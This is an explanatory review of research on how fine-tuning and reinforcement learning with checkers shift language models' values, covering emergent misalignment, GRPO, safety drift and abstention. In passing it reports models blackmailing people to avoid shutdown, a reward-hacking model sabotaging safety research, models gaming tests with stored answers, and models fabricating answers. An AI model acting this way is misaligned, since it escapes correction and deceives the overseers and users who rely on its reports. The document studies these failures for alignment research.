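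These results come from small models and multiple-choice tests, with no programming or long tasks. The most direct statement about the largest models is from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. He wrote in a January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart and agentic (able to act on its own over many steps). Leike reported no experiment to support this, so it is expert opinion, though he is in a good position to know.

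His remark was a footnote to his more hopeful argument that simple interventions are also very effective at steering models towards good conduct. In earlier tests, most models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with some examples of good behaviour, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for its reward model. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, he wrote, the rate of this kind of misconduct was "essentially 0". He called the company's best measure of alignment very imperfect, and noted that people could still read and understand what these models did.

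Changing a model's values may take little training because a model needs much the same knowledge to behave well or badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a multiple-choice test about obvious misconduct. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model chose the bad option less than 1% of the time. When asked to pick what a misaligned AI would choose, it did so 99% of the time. This shows that the model could already recognise what a badly behaved system would do, but not that its values changed, because the second instruction asks for a prediction.

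### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a small amount of training on one kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Evans described the basic experiment to Qureshi (2026) on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. The researchers take a well-behaved model and train it a little more on code with security flaws. The resulting model also deceives people, gives malicious advice and sometimes praises the Nazis, none of which was in the extra training data.

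Researchers measure the effect by asking open-ended questions and having another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer if it scores below 30 for alignment, scores above 50 for coherence, and falls outside the subject of the training. The last condition excludes expected results, such as bad answers about making money from a model trained on risky financial advice.

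The rate of misaligned answers varies with the training data and the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each trained narrowly in a different field, on 168 questions from outside that field. With eight answers to each question, the share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the model trained on medicine, 27.3% for sport and 34.5% for finance. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, training on insecure code causes this broader misalignment only in versions specialised for programming.

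Low rates of misaligned answers are weaker evidence that a model's values have changed. *Position* (2026), which argues that this field needs stronger evidence, fine-tuned models on unusual but benign data. In two such tests, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned, close to the 4.0% that another team found after training on deliberately bad code. Almost any unfamiliar training may make a model's conduct slightly worse, or the models may have become worse at answering. The paper's results can't distinguish between these explanations. Rates of around 30% are harder to dismiss this way, although they come from different models and questions.

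None of these rates measures capability. Requiring a coherent answer excludes gibberish, but a model can lose a good deal of skill and still answer coherently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that earlier tests can confuse misalignment with lost capability. Their benchmark measures capability, coherence and refusal alongside eight kinds of misconduct, and compares each model with one trained on matched benign data.

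Evans told Qureshi about a model trained by Anthropic that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. When researchers used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it made what Evans called a reasonable attempt to sabotage the work. A model that had lost much of its programming ability could not have done that. This is only one case, but it shows that serious misconduct and working skill can coexist.

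### Why values move together

Emergent misalignment also suggests that changing one value without affecting others is harder than talk of simple interventions implies. When researchers changed how a model writes code, its views on the Nazis also changed.

Evans's leading explanation is that the extra training changes which character the model plays. A character who sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be very strange, and pretraining text contains few examples of one. A character who is bad in general fits the new data just as well and is much more common in pretraining text. He stressed that this isn't a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits.

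Several studies of models' internal workings support the idea. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier findings that separately trained misaligned models end up with nearly the same internal pattern, and adds that the pattern can be found before the harmful training begins. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) linked such patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening single patterns in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the patterns in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. This method may also reduce capability, because Maiya and colleagues cite work in which capability falls as researchers adjust such patterns more strongly.

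In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the narrow behaviour without causing broader misalignment. They varied the learning schedule but found no convincing run in which the model learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The misalignment varied across questions, and the model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted where it would be worst.

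Good traits may also come in bundles, in which case rewarding candour in business advice might make a model more candid about everything. Evans expects that training a misaligned model on a narrow set of very ethical behaviour would improve its conduct elsewhere. This would give the shared-signal reply some support, but it would link values only to one another. The strong reading needs a link between values and skill, and the model that sabotaged the codebase could still program despite its bundle of bad traits.

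*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on incorrect answers in many different fields makes models misaligned, and that a small amount of benign data can reverse the effect, even when the data have nothing to do with alignment. Perhaps training a model to do careful, correct work also makes it more careful and honest in general. That would link capability to values without any rater judging conduct. The link would depend on what the training work is like, though, because a model that learns to pass tests by cheating is not practising careful, correct work.

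### Changing values on purpose and by accident

In most of these experiments, researchers chose data to change a model's conduct. Their success refutes the strong reading, because developers can realistically do the same. It doesn't show how often values drift when a developer only wants the model to program better.

The defender could therefore limit the claim to ordinary training, since no responsible company would release a malicious model on purpose. That is reasonable, but the reassurance then depends on companies' intentions and on how well they can predict the effects of their data. It also doesn't cover models like the three from Maiya and colleagues, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

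Those effects can be hard to predict. Evans's team trained a model on 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. Each fact was harmless on its own, so a filter that checked the examples separately would have found nothing wrong. The model began to identify as Hitler and to express his political views, although the researchers had excluded politics from the data.

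If values are easy to change, developers can also repair them easily, as Leike's example suggests, but they have to notice the problem first. Evans's team tried adding good data, retraining misaligned models on good behaviour, and giving the models an innocent explanation for the bad examples. The models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but often misbehaved again when a question resembled the original training. In one experiment, the team trained a model on normal recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

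Evans also thinks bad values are easier to train into a model than good ones. A model can be bad in many ways, whereas developers want one particular kind of good conduct almost all the time. If a billion people use a model each month and it seriously misbehaves towards one in a thousand, it harms a million of them. An intervention that takes little effort could make a model much better behaved on average and still leave it far from reliable enough, and any later reinforcement learning could change its values again.

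## What does training on checkable tasks reward, and what does it leave open?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's output instead of a rater, so anything the program doesn't check has no effect on the score. A developer can therefore make a model much better at mathematics without collecting any judgements about its conduct. Whether this separates capability from values depends on how the training affects conduct it doesn't score, and on how well the new skill transfers to work that no program can check.

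### From attempts to an update

DeepSeek's developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a program scores every one. GRPO then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

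The model writes 16 versions of the function that counts working days between two dates, and 4 pass all the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing version has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one version had passed, its advantage would have been 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all 16 pass or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

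The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces everything in a passing attempt, including a muddled step that happened to do no harm or a false claim of thorough testing at the end.

GRPO restrains its updates in two ways. It limits how far one update can move an answer's probability, and it subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as preference training does. In *DeepSeek-R1* the weight on that penalty was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Under the exact solution given earlier, a weight that small would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e to the power of 1,000 for each point of reward. The penalty therefore does little to keep the model near its starting point over a long run. The size of the change depends mostly on how long training lasts and what the model discovers.

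### Skill without preferences

The clearest case of capability gained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model with no preference training. Its developers started from a model that had only been pretrained, and they skipped supervised fine-tuning as well. They ran 10,400 steps of GRPO with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The reward had two parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The developers avoided reward models for this work because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

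On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the developers took the most common answer among 16 attempts, the score reached 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its steps and tried alternative methods, although nothing in the reward was specifically for checking. Attempts that included checking presumably passed more often, and that was enough to make checking more common.

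R1-Zero beat the finished DeepSeek-R1, which had been through imitation and preference training, on some tests. It scored 75.8 against 71.5 on GPQA-Diamond, the advanced science test, and 88.1 against 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. It was much weaker at programming, scoring 50.0 against 65.9 on LiveCodeBench.

It was also unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it followed explicit instructions only 46.6% of the time on IFEval, compared with 83.3% for the finished model. For the finished model, the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which made the output easier to follow but slightly reduced performance. Readability matters much less than honesty, but the developers wanted it and the original reward did not measure it. Training on that reward produced a model that was excellent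 at mathematics but hard to read.

Human preferences had some influence on R1-Zero, because its pretraining text contained answers from OpenAI's models, which raters had helped to train. The text also included a lot of worked reasoning in mathematics and code. The model scored 15.6% after pretraining on this text, and its later gain came from training with the checker.

### What a checker does to conduct

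The covariance rule applies to checkers as well as raters. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and half are candid, and candour is independent of correctness. The checker gives 2 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, so correctness rises from 50% to 88%. Candid answers score no better than the others on average, so candour stays at 50%.

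That is the neutral case, which holds only when candour and correctness are unrelated. In programming they are often related. A model can write a function that actually counts working days, or it can take a shortcut, such as storing the answers for dates it expects the tests to use. Suppose its attempts start out in the proportions below.

| Attempt | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
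|---|---|---|---|
| Passes honestly | 2 | 20% | 41.6% |
| Passes by a shortcut | 2 | 20% | 41.6% |
| Fails honestly | 0 | 50% | 14.1% |
| Fails with a shortcut | 0 | 10% | 2.8% |

The pass rate rises from 40% to 83%, but the share of attempts that use shortcuts also rises, from 30% to 44%. The checker rewards passing shortcuts and honest passes equally, and both grow at the same rate. Shortcuts become more common because two thirds of them pass, compared with only 29% of honest attempts.

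With more pressure, passes approach 100% and shortcuts approach 50%, because half of the passing attempts used a shortcut. In this calculation, a pass-or-fail checker can't push shortcuts any higher, because it scores every pass the same. But the calculation assumes that the model can learn to produce more of the honest attempts that succeed. On a very hard problem, the model may be unable to predict which honest attempts will work, and can control only whether to take a shortcut. Shortcuts then reach 48% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 0.1. This gives some reason to expect the worst effects on problems just beyond a model's ability, where honest attempts rarely succeed.

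If the developer improves the tests by adding hidden dates that defeat every shortcut, the same training cuts shortcuts from 30% to 13%. A checker can therefore protect honest work to the extent that dishonest work fails the tests. It doesn't protect conduct that doesn't affect the result, such as telling the user that the function ignores public holidays.

So training on checkable tasks neither teaches values nor preserves the ones a model already has. The model's values shift toward whatever behavior accompanies success, which can as easily be care as cheating. An invented example can't show how far real models shift on safety or honesty. That requires measurements before and after training.

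### Does the skill reach open-ended work?

The first premise of the shared-signal reply is about open-ended tasks, so R1-Zero's skill at mathematics would refute it only if this kind of skill carries over to those tasks.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. Gains transferred consistently better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. Because the models differed in many other ways, the researchers then ran a controlled comparison. They trained one copy of the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, rewarding correct answers to a set of mathematics problems, and another copy to imitate a larger model's correct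 solutions to the same problems.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
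| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Training on mathematics alone improved performance in science and programming, which is evidence of transfer between checkable subjects but much weaker evidence about ordinary requests. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tests that need little reasoning, the result is 29%. It falls to about 5% without CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, on which the score almost tripled from a very low start. A capable model that scores 10% on such questions is probably failing to answer in the expected form, so much of the gain may come from answering in that form rather than from new skill. Every test in the set also has an answer key, and none involves writing an essay or a business plan.

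The comparison also measured how much each kind of training changed the model's choice of words. On IFEval's instructions, the divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning, against 0.283 for a copy trained to imitate short solutions. For a request to write a resignation email, reinforcement learning changed the ranking of only 14 tokens, while imitation of long solutions changed 158. If a model writes nearly the same emails as before, they are probably about as polite. A modest run of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone therefore seems to do little good or harm outside mathematics.

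Longer training has worse side effects. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that publicly available reasoning models had become worse at perception (reading images correctly) and faithfulness (usually, keeping to the evidence supplied). The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model offers limited protection, because developers calculate it on the current training task. A model trained on geometry is penalized for changing its answers about triangles, but not its answers about a photograph or a lease.

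To keep a model from losing general skills, Phan and colleagues mix older kinds of task back into training and continually shift the emphasis towards those on which the model is getting worse. This preserved general skills and improved reasoning in two small vision-language models. The method works only for skills that the developer thinks to include and can score, so it would preserve candour only under the same conditions.

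In *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike writes that his colleagues spent much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, his term for those without a clear measure of success, and made little progress. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from reasoning. If that is generally true, a model that has learned to reason at length about mathematics has gained little that would help the baker.

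The finding may not hold generally. To collect labels, people have to judge the answers, and the tasks they can judge quickly may be the ones where long thought adds least. A plan for a second shop, for example, has rents, wages and forecasts to reconcile, and a better reasoner would get those sums right. Leike also suggests ways round the problem. Models could try many research ideas, including unpromising ones, and people could filter the results afterwards. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that progress in mathematics brings equal progress in judgement, especially since it comes from people who had good reason to want the transfer to work.

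DeepSeek's results on this point are mixed. The round of training with automatic checks lowered the finished model's score on Arena-Hard but raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, the other chat test, from 50.1 to 55.8. The developers concluded that such training had limited influence on tests of what users prefer.

This evidence supports a weaker version of the first premise. Training on checkable tasks can teach skills in mathematics, science and code, and open-ended work uses some of those skills. Nobody has shown that such training can teach the other skills that open-ended work requires.

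### New ability, or old ability drawn out?

Researchers also dispute whether checkers add ability at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods mostly make a model more dependable at what it could already do. Like Qwen3's developers, they compared single attempts with the best of many, before and after training.

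The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the untrained versions caught up and then did better. On Minerva, a mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In another experiment, the average single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 during training, while the proportion the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

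The researchers checked whether lucky guesses could explain this, since a model that guesses often enough will sometimes hit the right number. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest school mathematics problems. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one chain of reasoning was sound. Programming showed the same overall pattern, and guessing almost never produces code that passes every test.

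Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A on 40% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 21%, but given 256 attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly solve both. If training then raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, the average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve B, however many attempts it gets.

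GRPO makes that outcome fairly likely. With a 2% success rate and 16 attempts per visit, about 72% of visits to problem B contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile it learns habits from A that may not suit B. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found this in practice in *RLVR vs. Distillation*, where training raised accuracy on the easier questions at the expense of the hardest ones.

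Several replies in 2026 dispute the conclusion that checkers add nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the original model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The model stopped solving other problems at the same time, so the gains didn't show in the total. However, 256 failures don't prove that a problem was out of reach. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so some problems would look newly solvable in a second test even without training. The paper's second experiment avoids this issue. After training only on a group of very hard problems, the model had a higher overall score with 256 attempts than the original model on difficult tests.

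Studies of models' internal workings give mixed evidence on whether training on checkable tasks changes more than a model's outputs. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors and concluded that training had changed the models' final outputs without reshaping those representations. Both could be right, since they examined different things.

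*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) seems to offer the most useful way to think about the dispute. A long solution works only if every step is correct, so small improvements in accuracy at each step compound. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. The model has learned no new step, yet it can now do something that was practically impossible before. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

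Yue and colleagues studied only models of up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more training would change the result. They found that imitating a stronger model does extend what a model can solve, although Kim and colleagues suspect this happens only when the stronger model supplies new knowledge.

The shared-signal reply loses the same part of its first premise whether training on checkable tasks creates ability or only draws out ability that pretraining had already produced, because in both cases the ability comes from a source other than preference feedback.

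Training that only draws out an existing skill can still make a model much more useful, because it makes the skill dependable. A program can pick the one right answer out of 256 attempts at a mathematics problem, but nobody can do the same with 256 plans for a bakery, so a planning skill helps the baker only if it appears reliably. By this standard, R1-Zero became far more capable, wherever its ability came from. Training can also turn a cheat that a pretrained model tries once in a hundred attempts into its normal way of working, if the cheat passes more often than honest effort does.

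### Rewards from the world

Open-ended work lacks a checker, and many developers try to make up for this with better raters. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, propose using the results of the model's actions instead. They object that people give preference feedback before seeing any results. A rater reads a proposed treatment or business plan and decides whether it looks good. The model therefore can't learn a strategy that raters undervalue, which usually puts what they call an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance.

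A model trained on raters' preferences would learn not to suggest that the baker close her first shop and sell only to restaurants if the raters thought this absurd, even if it were the best advice. A model rewarded according to her actual profits could find out that it works. Silver and Sutton propose many such rewards. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a scientific system from the measured strength of a new material. They cite AlphaProof as a precedent. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks them.

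The ceiling is probably higher than they imply, because raters can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Anthropic's crowdworkers seem to have done this when they preferred a model's replies to those of professional writers. But there is still a ceiling where raters can't recognise the better answer, and the pessimists' argument about values starts from those same cases.

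Results also arrive slowly. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn continuously over months or years, instead of in short conversations, so that they can learn from late results. A model would then be able to learn from whether a bakery succeeded, but it would see far fewer than 5.3 million such results.

Rewards measured in the world work like checkers that cover more tasks, and they leave the same gap. A bakery's profit rises when the bread improves, but also when the baker underpays her staff or misleads customers about ingredients, at least until someone finds out. Silver and Sutton recognise that a single measured reward is a poor guide to what a user wants. They propose a neural network that would combine many measurements into one reward based on the user's request, with the combination adjusted over time according to the user's satisfaction. User feedback would be the overall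 goal, but most of the day-to-day learning would come from measured results. They hope that a small amount of human data could steer a great deal of learning this way.

This again lets a person overrule the checker. The baker would be in a better position to judge than raters in ordinary preference training, because she would see how things turned out and not just how a plan sounded. But she can correct only what she notices. If sales are up because the model has been writing false reviews of her competitors, she may be very satisfied without knowing the reason. OpenAI said its trouble with GPT-4o came partly from giving weight to this kind of user approval.

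In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly by reinforcement learning, but strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such a system obey people or care about them. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that familiar failures will become common again because developers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. Silver and Sutton's reward network partly addresses this, since it would take the user's request as an input. But it would also be a reward model, and DeepSeek's developers had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

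Byrnes is much less worried about the reasoning models of 2025. In the discussion of his post, he wrote that a minor fault in training probably explained the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. He argued that if a model can learn that correct answers are good, it can also learn that flagrant lying and cheating are bad, since feedback on both is easy to get. Another participant replied that developers will patch every kind of cheating they can test for, and that the patches will work until a model meets a situation nobody tested.

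One reader of his post suggested that developers might have to fix the problem anyway. If a model that games its rewards can't reach extreme capability, developers who want that capability will have to stop the gaming, which will also help alignment. Capability and values would then be linked through developers' need for a working product, even without a shared training signal. This is plausible for cheating that spoils the product, such as code that fails as soon as a customer runs it, but developers have much less reason to fix shortcuts that customers never discover.

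The models Byrnes fears differ from present ones mainly in where their behaviour comes from. He argues that today's language models get most of their tendencies from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning merely favours some of these over others. Huan and colleagues' measurements fit that description, since training on mathematics hardly changed how their model wrote an email. In the systems Byrnes fears, which he thinks Silver and Sutton also have in mind, nearly all behaviour would come from reinforcement learning. The decency a model absorbs from human writing would then matter much less, and what the reward contains would matter more.

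Byrnes thinks people are kind partly because their innate rewards include social ones, such as a drive to feel liked and admired. A reward based on profits or exam results has nothing equivalent. He wants researchers to figure out how human social instincts work so that developers could build something similar into an AI system's rewards, but he describes this as a useful line of research, not a plan.

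## Does training on checkable tasks change values already trained in?

Many developers begin reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with a model that has already learned to behave as an assistant, which refuses to help with crimes and sometimes admits what it doesn't know. By the covariance rule, training with a checker should not change these habits if they are unrelated to passing. Researchers have tested this by measuring models' conduct before and after such training. Some found almost no change, but in one study the trained model broke an explicit rule in nearly every attempt. The results differ mostly because the training runs rewarded different behavior.

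### What a bound on drift can promise

The most formal argument that values survive comes from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They assume that a model answers a prompt by settling on a general pattern of reasoning, which they call a token path, and then writing it out. Each path has a fixed chance g of being correct and a fixed chance s of being safe. Training that runs to completion multiplies each path's probability by w = exp(g/β) and rescales, as in the exact solution given earlier. The new safety rate is E[s·w]/E[w], so

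change in safety = E[s·w]/E[w] − E[s] = Cov(s, w)/E[w]

where every average is over the starting model. Cho and colleagues present the size of this quantity as an upper limit on drift. Under their assumptions it is the exact drift, and it amounts to the covariance rule added up over the whole of training.

If safety and correctness are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. That assumption fails in the earlier example of the working-days function, where shortcuts passed more often than honest attempts.

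Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit for prompts where independence fails. The drift can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, which is the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² under the starting model. Suppose every path either always succeeds or always fails, and training raises the model's success rate from p to 100%. The limit is then √(1/p − 1). For p = 90%, safety could change by up to 33 percentage points, and for p = 50% by up to 100 points, which includes every possible change. The penalty weights in their own training were 0.0001 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter one. With weights that small, the formula predicts success near 100%, so the limit rules out no change in safety on any problem that the starting model failed at least half the time.

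The formula treats each prompt separately, so it also can't show whether training a model on algebra changes its answers about burglary, and an experiment is needed to find out.

### Refusals after training with a sound checker

Cho and colleagues ran that experiment with Qwen2.5 models. They gave each model five sets of harmful prompts before and after training and used a classifier to label each reply as harmful or not. They cite earlier reports, including one by Huang and colleagues on a "safety tax", that safety guardrails erode when developers train models for particular tasks. They compared models trained with a checker to two that had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions, to see whether the training method matters.

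Averaged over all the models and prompts, training with a checker lowered the rate of harmful replies by 3.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 24.8. The individual results are less consistent. The table shows results for the largest set, with 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Checker, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
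| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Checker, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Checker, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Checker, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Checker, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Checker, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

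The average improvement comes largely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was not an assistant and had little good behavior to lose. The three "Instruct" models trained with a checker are the best test of whether existing values survive, and all three became slightly more harmful on these prompts. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the increase is nearly four times its standard error. On the four smaller sets, which total 418 prompts, that model's rate of harmful responses stayed within three points of its starting value. "Maintains safety guardrails" is a fair description compared with imitation, but it slightly overstates the result on its own.

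The two imitation models also learned from different material than the checker-trained ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, avoided this problem by training the same four small assistants on the same mathematics and programming problems, both by imitation and with a checker. They measured 15 traits, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias and attitudes to being shut down.

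Imitation moved a trait by 4.96 percentage points on average, and training with a checker moved it by 1.53. In a statistical test, 47 of the 60 combinations of model and trait stayed within five points of their starting value after training with a checker. Three clearly moved further, and the result was inconclusive for the other ten. After imitation, 18 clearly did so. These shifts were improvements about as often as they were losses, so imitation seems to change a model's conduct without consistently making it worse.

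The two methods probably differ so much because reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more common, whereas imitation trains the model to reproduce text it didn't write. Huan and colleagues likewise found that imitation changed a model's choice of words far more than reinforcement learning did.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model can limit the damage from imitation training. When Elcock and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the average shift in two of their models fell from 4.7 points to 4.3, 3.8 and 2.3. The penalty also undid some improvements, because it pulls the model back towards its old behaviour, good or bad. Even 0.05 is 50 times the weight Cho and colleagues used for their larger model, which still kept most of its refusals. They also stopped training early. So models trained with a checker probably stay stable more because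 they learn from their own answers and train fairly briefly than because of the penalty.

### Saying "I don't know"

A set of algebra problems never includes a request to help a burglar, but it constantly gives a model opportunities to guess, and a checker rewards guessing.

Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but its guesses are right one time in five. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average, and saying "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model starts out doing each half the time and can't tell which guesses will be right, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(2), or about 7.4. The model then says "I don't know" 12% of the time instead of 50%. Training has weakened a good habit, even though the checker is perfectly accurate and the model hasn't cheated.

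*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested that habit with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise and others lack a necessary detail. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight, or at least points out that it's missing. The researchers also took ordinary mathematics and science questions and deleted everything before the final sentence.

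Two reasoning models abstained from answering 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. They often made up details missing from the question, sometimes after expressing doubt in their own reasoning. Letting them reason longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at abstaining.

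That 24% is poor evidence about the effect of training with a checker, because both models had learned by imitation. One was s1.1, the model that gave harmful replies to half the prompts in Cho and colleagues' largest set. The direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training as a whole made the model more likely to abstain in most kinds of case, though not when the question left out necessary context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with a checker, made it less likely to abstain. These results come from a single training sequence on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the grading model's judgments matched people's 88% of the time, so a small effect should be treated with some caution.

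Elcock and colleagues' results fit it, though. They found three clear shifts after training with a checker. In one, Llama 3.1 8B became more willing to answer questions designed to provoke fabrication, and so hallucinated much more. The other two were improvements, in resisting manipulative requests and in rejecting stereotypes.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the latter. This suggests that the failure often isn't due to a lack of skill in recognizing unanswerable questions. If so, it comes from what the model tries to do, which makes it a matter of values in the sense used here.

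The same reasoning suggests a fairly easy fix, to include unanswerable problems in training and reward the model for noticing them. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend such training data, and they found that a carefully written instruction also helps. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models reason at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, and that they abstain more after training that rewards efficiency. This training improves conduct indirectly, because abstaining happens to go along with the efficiency that the reward measures.

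### Informing and being kind

Suppose someone bakes a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks a friend how it tasted. The friend could be informative and say "it was terrible", or be kind and say "it was good". People who want to be both tend to choose something like "it wasn't amazing". In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave scenes like this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had them choose from eight possible replies.

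The researchers then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for human politeness. In it, a speaker weighs how much a remark tells the listener, how good it makes the listener feel, and how the speaker will come across. One number, φ, runs from 0 for a speaker who wants to seem purely kind to 1 for one who wants to seem purely informative. Human speakers had a φ of 0.49 when asked to be informative and 0.37 when asked to be kind.

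Models that reasoned briefly before answering had a φ about 0.23 higher than models that didn't reason, roughly twice the gap between the two groups of people. Reasoning for longer made no further difference. The increase could be good or bad. A reasoning model might be more willing to tell the baker that her second shop will fail, which would mean less sycophancy, or it might just be blunter about her cakes.

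The cause is uncertain as well. The OpenAI and Google comparisons used different released models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, which differ in much more than training on checkable tasks. When models were instructed to make people feel good, a little reasoning strengthened that aim too, moving them sharply towards a pattern that Murthy and colleagues associate with sycophancy. So the results don't show that training with a checker changed the models' values, because thinking before answering may exaggerate whatever a model was already inclined or instructed to do.

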